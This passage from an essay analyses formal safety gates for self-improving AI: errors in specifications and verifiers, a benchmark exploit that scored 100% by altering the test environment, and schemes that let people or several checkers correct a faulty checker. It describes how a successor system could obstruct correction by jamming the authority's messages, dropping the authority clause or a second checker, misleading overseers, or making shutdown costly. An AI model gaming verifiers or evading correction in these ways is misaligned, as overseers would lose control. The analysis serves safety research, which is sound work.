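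*Formal Conjectures* (2026), from Google DeepMind and several universities, describes a larger collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open research problems. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics have reviewed every contribution from the start, and outside experts audited the first set before its release. Contributors have still had to fix 291 unfaithful statements.

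Of these mistakes, 48% misrepresented the source, for example by leaving out a condition. Another 35% came from overlooking details of how Lean represents things. Subtraction in Lean's whole numbers stops at 0, so 3 − 5 is 0. One contributor tried to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but no polynomial met the definition. Lean gives every polynomial a coefficient for each power of x, and the coefficients beyond the highest power that appears are all 0, which is even. In 16 cases the mistake was in the source, so a faithful translation would have copied it.

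DeepMind's prover AlphaProof regularly tries to prove or disprove the statements in the collection. According to *Formal Conjectures*, when people inspect the results, they mostly find faulty statements. A prover searches for any proof that the checker will accept, and the shortest one often relies on a mistake in the statement.

Problem 728 in a collection of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős illustrates such a route. The task is to find whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, with a + b exceeding n by more than a certain multiple of log n. The written source left out an upper limit on a + b. Without that limit, we can choose a large n and set a = b = n. Both products are then n! × n!, so the first divides the second. This answers the question as written but has nothing to do with what Erdős wanted to know.

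The mathematician Baez reports that Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of the formal statement of Erdős problem 480, which relied on an error in that statement.

Problem 124 is a less clear-cut case. Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, gave Aristotle a formal version from DeepMind's collection in November 2025, and Aristotle proved it in Lean. The formal version contained an unintended extra assumption, but this did no harm because Aristotle's proof didn't use it. The more serious discrepancy was that Erdős had asked two versions of the question, and Aristotle had solved the easier one. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, explained this in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion that Nguyễn (2025) started on the Lean community's chat site. Aristotle's proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder version.

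Bloom called the proof correct, and speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version both times and written it down wrongly. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who says more firmly that Erdős left out a key condition, which made the problem a consequence of a known result. Nobody noticed this for almost thirty years, until Aristotle solved the problem within hours. Bloom pointed out that few people had seriously tried, so the delay is weak evidence of how hard the gap was to find. A gate's specification could likewise contain a mistake that goes unnoticed because nobody has had a reason to attack it.

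Designers can look for such mistakes before they freeze anything. Contributors to DeepMind's collection test their definitions by proving simple facts that should follow from them, and the collection now has 2,144 statements of this kind. The drug pump's designers could likewise list doses they know to be right or wrong and check that S sorts them correctly. This check would immediately catch the dose of 6 mg every 2 hours if someone thought to list it.

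These tests miss some errors. The collection includes a frozen set of 100 statements, drawn at random from those that aren't open problems. A later audit found that at least 14 of them were unfaithful. Seven had changed slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the originals, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than they should have been. The maintainers never correct a frozen snapshot, so that everyone can compare results on the same problems. They put corrections in the next version instead, which they can do because people outside the benchmark write that version.

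### Tests that rewarded the wrong thing

Self-improving systems that rely on tests instead of proofs also need someone to write down what counts as success. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) use the word "verifier" much more loosely than Scrivens does, for any program that judges an AI system's attempt at a task. They point out that self-improving systems select each new version by the verdicts of a verifier that somebody wrote beforehand. The system has no other way to tell whether an attempt succeeded, so if the verifier has a flaw, the system gets better at exploiting it.

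SWE-bench is a benchmark that measures how well AI systems fix problems in real software by running tests on their fixes. When 93 developers reviewed 1,699 of its tasks, they flagged 61.1% because the tests could reject valid solutions, and 68.3% of the tasks were discarded. The benchmark's "Verified" version took 500 tasks from those that remained. A year later, 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong fixes. So a large and expensive review still left about 5% of the tasks with known errors that an optimiser can exploit.

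One exploit scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks without solving any tasks. The official verifiers ran their tests inside an environment that the AI system or its code could alter, then accepted the output. A better specification of success would not have prevented this, because the mistake was in the boundary between what the system could change and what it couldn't. Leaving a gate's drivers open to change would be the same kind of mistake.

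Zhang and colleagues studied whether AI systems could write verifiers. Their system, Veritas, is given a task without any solutions and writes a program to judge future attempts. This is difficult partly because task descriptions leave a lot out. For example, a request to refund a customer doesn't include the rules that the agent must get confirmation before the refund and report back afterwards, because those are in the company's policy. A verifier that checks only the request will accept attempts that break these rules.

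In their experiments, though, when AI systems delivered a working verifier, it erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions. Many of the human-written tests in SWE-bench also rejected correct solutions, whereas the errors in miniF2F mostly made problems too easy. Designers therefore can't assume that later generations will be able to repair their mistakes. People can relax a test that turns out to be too strict, but nobody could relax the gate in a chain where only the gate can approve changes.

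Veritas went through its own self-improvement loop, in which a model or the researchers proposed changes to its instructions. A change was kept only if the resulting verifiers agreed better with the benchmarks' official verdicts, so the loop depended on older verifiers, which the researchers had screened first. Four changes were kept from 32 rounds, including a principle that each check should be as loose as possible while still separating correct attempts from wrong ones. A gate's designers have a further reason to follow that principle, because a later generation can tighten a loose check but can't loosen a strict one. They also have a strong reason to hesitate, since a harmful action that gets through a loose check may do damage that later tightening won't undo.

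## Letting people or several checkers correct the checker

Mistakes in a specification become permanent when only the checker can approve changes to the specification. To avoid this, designers could let people, but not the AI systems in the chain, change the checker, or they could install several checkers that can overrule a faulty one. These arrangements can remove mistakes that a frozen checker would preserve, but each relies on another assumption that nobody has proved.

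### Proved safe, or authorised

The simplest arrangement adds a clause to the gate for a named authority, such as a regulator. Write Auth(b) for "the authority has approved action b". The system may carry out an outward action b only if T proves

S(b) ∨ Auth(b).

The enlarged condition requires each action to be safe or authorised. A change to the system passes if the authority has approved it, or if T proves that every later action will have a proof that it meets this condition.

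In the example with eight actions, S wrongly forbids action 7, and no series of changes that the old gate would approve can restore it. With the clause, the authority can restore action 7 in one step by approving a new specification. The authority can also approve a stronger logic, which T could never approve.

Löb's theorem doesn't make T accept every action here, as it did under the condition D(b) ↔ S(b) ∨ □D(b). The clause looks similar, but Auth(b) is about what the authority did, not what T can prove. If the authority were a program known to approve whatever T proved acceptable, the two conditions would be the same and the gate would accept everything.

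Weaver considers a similar way of widening the conditions for action, which would let a machine that may act on a proof of A also act on a proof that A is provable. If T is sound, A is then true, but nothing comparable connects an approval with safety. Anyone who relies on the clause needs a further premise:

for every action b, if the authority approves b, then b is safe.

This means trusting all of the authority's decisions before it has made any. The designers can't make the premise harmless by adding "Auth(b) → S(b)" to T as an axiom. If the authority rightly approved action 7, which T proves that S forbids, T would contain a contradiction and the gate would accept every action.

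The gate receives only a message, so it also needs a way to check that the message came from the authority. The usual solution is a digital signature, a number that is easy to check but very hard to produce without a secret key. As a toy example, let a signature on the number m be any number s whose cube leaves the remainder m when divided by 33. Then 7 is a signature on 13, because 7³ = 343 = 10 × 33 + 13.

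Every number from 0 to 32 has a signature of this kind. Real schemes use far larger numbers, which makes a signature hard to find, but one may still exist for every message. So if the designers define Auth(b) as "there is a valid signature on b", T may be able to prove Auth(b) for every action without anyone using the key. The gate has to test a particular signature it has received, just as it has to check a particular proof instead of relying on one existing.

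Even then, a thief might steal the key, or an official might sign a file that differs from the one on the screen. Nobody has proved that outsiders can't forge these signatures. Their security depends on certain calculations being too hard to carry out, and later generations of proposers may be much better at such calculations than anyone is now.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose controlling dangerous devices with "provable contracts", formal rules checked by secure hardware before a device acts. A "meta-contract" governs how people create or change these rules, for instance by setting a voting procedure. They also warn that advanced AI could probably manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, which makes a small, powerful group a target.

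A larger group is harder to corrupt, but the voting threshold matters too. If five of nine members must approve a change, an attacker must control five members either to pass a bad change or to block a good one. If eight must approve, the attacker needs eight to pass a bad change but only two to block a good one. The designers could also set limits that no vote can override, but a mistake in those limits would be permanent.

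### A checker that expires

One use Tegmark and Omohundro suggest for secure hardware is "mortal AI", code with a built-in expiry date. The hardware contains a clock and does not run the code after that date. In another version, the hardware needs a steady supply of digital tokens that expire after a short time. The issuer can shut down every system that depends on the tokens by no longer issuing them.

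A checker with an expiry date stops unless someone renews it, whereas under the authority clause a faulty checker stays in use until the authority replaces it. An attacker who wants to keep a faulty checker running therefore has to obtain a renewal rather than just delay a decision. The designers still have to trust the clock and the people who renew the checker, who may come to sign every renewal out of habit. They also have to trust that stopping the checker is harmless.

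Whether stopping is harmless depends on what the system is doing at the time. The register machine on a workbench can stop at any moment. The drug pump can stop safely only if a nurse takes over, and a robot arm holding a heavy load has to put it down first. The designers could require each action to come with a proof that no harm will follow if the system stops on the expiry date. This would prevent the system from starting a ten-hour operation an hour before it expires. But the proof would need axioms about what people will do after the system stops, such as that the nurse will come.

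Stopping also tends to become more dangerous with time. After a system has run a region's power grid for twenty years, nobody may be left who can run the grid without it. The people who decide on renewal would then have to renew the checker even if they knew it was faulty. A proposer could bring this about without breaking any rule, because the system would only need to be useful.

A short expiry period limits how long a faulty checker can run, but it gives the checker more chances to stop by accident. Suppose each renewal has a 0.1% chance of failing because of a lost message or a broken computer. The chance of an accidental stop in a year is then 0.1% with yearly renewal and 1 − 0.999^365, or about 31%, with daily renewal. An attacker could also stop the checker deliberately. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge a similar problem with hardware that disables itself when it detects tampering,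 since an attacker can use that feature to disable it.

### Several checkers that must agree

The designers could instead have different teams write several checkers, and let the system act only when all of them accept a proof. Assume again that each checker has a 1% chance of a flaw that lets unsafe actions through. If the flaws are independent, the chance that two checkers are both flawed is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

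Now suppose that a tenth of the flaws are shared, for instance because the teams copied the same piece of code or misread the same rule. Each checker's 1% then consists of a 0.1% chance of a flaw that all the checkers have and a 0.9% chance of one of its own. The chance that both checkers are flawed is about

0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.001081, or about 0.11%.

This is roughly eleven times the figure for independent flaws, and adding a third checker hardly reduces it.

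| Checkers that must agree | Chance that all are flawed, if flaws are independent | Chance that all are flawed, if a tenth are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% |

Nobody knows what fraction of their flaws different checkers have in common. Nanoda and Lean4Lean each shared a bug with Lean's kernel, so an estimate of one tenth may well be too low.

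If all the checkers must agree, a single faulty one can block every action, including its own replacement. Requiring only two of three to agree avoids this, because two sound checkers can approve a replacement for the third. The chance that at least two of the three are flawed is about 0.03% if flaws are independent and 0.12% if a tenth of flaws are shared. But the checkers may grow more alike as the system replaces them. If the same proposer writes all the replacements, checkers originally written by separate teams will eventually all have the same author.

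These figures are also based on the assumption that flaws are accidental. Tegmark and Omohundro note that John von Neumann's lectures on building reliable machines from unreliable parts used a probabilistic model of failure, and they call for a model that also covers deliberate attacks. In one such attack, a proposer searches for a single proof that fools every checker.

A mistake in a specification that the checkers share defeats all of them, as it would with the fifty checkers that accept 6 mg every 2 hours. If there is a 1% chance that the specification permits something harmful, two perfect checkers leave that 1% unchanged. The same goes for the axioms about the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which sets out a framework for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, gives a simple bound. If a model of the world has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a plan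 that someone has proved safe in the model will meet its specification for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

If each step has a one in a million chance of error, the guaranteed chance of completing a million steps without an error is only about 37%, however many checkers have accepted the proof.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests using several specifications, because it is hard to write an adequate one. For the drug pump, one team might require that the dose in milligrams and the interval in hours add up to 8 and multiply to 12, while another requires a total of 7 to 9 mg a day. Both specifications permit 2 mg every 6 hours. The first also permits 6 mg every 2 hours, but the second rejects it because it would come to 72 mg a day.

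Requiring an action to meet every specification removes mistakes that permit too much, but it keeps every mistake that forbids too much. A majority rule can correct both kinds. In the example with eight actions, the designers wanted to permit 1 to 4 and 7. Suppose three teams write these specifications:

- The first permits 1 to 6.
- The second permits 1 to 4, 7 and 8.
- The third permits 1 to 4 and 7.

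Only actions 1 to 4 meet all three. Actions 1 to 4 and 7 each meet at least two, and these are exactly the actions the designers wanted to permit. But if two teams had misunderstood the designers in the same way about action 7, the majority would have been wrong too.

### AI systems draft and people judge

People could also make the final decision on corrections that AI systems draft. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks ways of obtaining a specification by how much safety they would provide if they worked, from Level 0 (no specification) to Level 7 (a complete description of everything people might want). At Level 5, AI systems write a specification in parts and people audit every part. This ranks above specifications people write by hand for a few simple properties (Level 3) and below those they write by hand for comprehensive safety (Level 6).

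Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write programs and proofs, but not the proof checker. People would keep control of the specification, with AI helping to make it complete. They think people need to understand only the specification and a checker of perhaps a few hundred lines, not the proofs. They give the example of Metamath, a proof system with a 300-line Python checker.

People can read 300 lines, but a specification for a system that acts freely in the world might be far longer, and auditing each part separately isn't enough. In the drug pump's specification, "the sum is 8" and "the product is 12" are both true of the correct dose, so an auditor could approve each one and miss that together they still allow the two numbers to be swapped. Expert review did not catch every unfaithful statement in DeepMind's collection either.

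An untrusted AI drafter can also keep submitting bad drafts until the judges approve one. Suppose the judges have a 1% chance of wrongly approving each bad draft, independently of the others. If the drafter submits a hundred bad drafts, the chance that the judges approve at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The judges could limit the number of submissions, or stop using a drafter that submits a bad draft.

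A checker can make the judges' task easier by establishing exactly what a draft would change. For a draft that restores action 7, it could require a proof that, for every action b,

S′(b) ↔ (S(b) ∨ b is action 7).

The judges then know that the new specification adds action 7 and changes nothing else, so they only have to decide whether action 7 is acceptable. This works well when the difference is small and easy to describe. But if the new specification redefines "harm", the exact difference may be a list of situations too long for anyone to read.

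Letting people correct the checker means trusting their understanding without proof, and that trust covers only what they understand. If they ask another AI system to explain a draft, they are also trusting its explanation. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page about Demski's work as a mentor in that training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a related project. It uses one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent AI progress, to study when one should trust the other.

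### Whether successors would obstruct a correction

All these arrangements fail if a successor can prevent people from using them. Every action must pass the gate, but the gate blocks this interference only if the specification forbids it.

The drug pump's specification covers only two numbers. Suppose the proposer offers the action "write 2 and 6, and jam the radio link that carries the authority's messages". T proves that the sum is 8 and the product is 12, so the gate accepts the action.

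A successor can even remove the authority clause. Suppose it proposes a new gate that accepts only actions with a proof of safety, whether or not the authority has approved them. Since S(c) implies S(c) ∨ Auth(c) for every action c, the new test is stricter than the old one, so the gate approves the change, as it does any tightening. The authority could then no longer restore action 7, and the mistake would be permanent.

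A second checker is no better protected if the inward clause requires only that later actions have proofs in T. T can prove from the first checker's code that whatever it accepts has such a proof, so the gate will approve removing the second checker as unnecessary. The designers included the second checker in case that reasoning was wrong, for instance because the processor doesn't behave as T describes, but proofs in T can't allow for the possibility that T is wrong.

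Successors can't remove an expiry date if the designers write it into the condition that every action must meet. The gate would reject any successor that could run past the date, because its actions would then violate that condition. If the date exists only in a separate timer that the specification doesn't mention, a successor can remove the timer. A successor could also give up the possibility of renewal, because that too is a stricter rule, and the system would then stop for good.

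To prevent obstruction, the designers have to require the system to keep the means of correction and not interfere with the people who use them. The requirement to keep a piece of code in place is fairly easy to state formally, but a ban on interference is much harder. A successor can influence the authority's decision by sending accurate or false evidence that a proposed correction is mistaken, and the authority would want to permit only the accurate evidence. A specification that applies to each action separately might also allow a thousand individually harmless messages that together mislead the authority.

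In *Seeking Collaborators*, a post inviting people to work on tiling, Demski says one aim of the research is to model whether AI systems will choose to interfere with human decisions. Demski argues that if a system would remove its safety constraints when given the chance, its designers are in effect fighting it, so they should build precautions that the system will preserve, even if they don't plan to let it change itself.

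Demski's later work also distinguishes less sharply between changing the system and acting on the world. According to *understanding trust project update*, the earlier paper *Understanding Trust* treated self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects were known and certain. A 2025 paper, *Communication & Trust*, assumes that the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its own computation. Such a model would include that risk for jamming a radio link, even if the designers had classed jamming as an outward action.

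### A fixed top level, or properties of the whole system

A reader of *Seeking Collaborators* asked whether the Löbian obstacle needed solving at all. The reader thought solving it mattered for an AI that improves itself without limit until it is superintelligent, but made the research considerably harder. They preferred to assume a "fixed meta level", a part of the learning algorithm that never changes, as long as the AI beneath it can still become very powerful. That might make it easier to prove, or at least argue, that the AI would end up with desirable properties. A frozen checker is such a fixed level.

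Demski replied that he was no longer interested in the approach based on Löb's theorem, because probabilistic results about tiling seemed strong enough and relied on solutions that looked less suspicious. He also thought that proving every action safe was worse than proving safety properties of the whole system. Those proofs would have to show that the properties carry over to successors under assumptions that are as reasonable as possible. Researchers would also check what happens when the assumptions are not exactly true.

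Demski and the reader then discussed how anyone could know that a system with an unknown algorithm, such as one produced by deep learning, was not improving itself without limit. The reader suggested that arguments about what the system converges to might settle this. Demski objected that the system might contain inner agents with their own views about self-improvement, and that an interesting learning system would take too long to converge for those arguments to help. The reader answered that a good enough guarantee for the whole system would mean that any inner agents were too limited and contained to start improving themselves.

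Demski's objection is weaker against a checker that stands outside the learned part of the system, because the checker's guarantee doesn't depend on the learned part's goals or how it works. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* similarly argues that a guarantee about an AI's output can hold even if nobody can interpret the AI. This is the main advantage of checking actions separately. A proof about the whole system needs assumptions about how its parts reason, and nobody can describe systems like today's well enough to support such a proof.

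The claim that successors will leave people able to correct the system is about long series of actions by many generations. A proof about the whole system could address that claim directly, but a gate that checks single actions can protect people's ability to correct the system only if the designers manage to express it as a requirement on each action.
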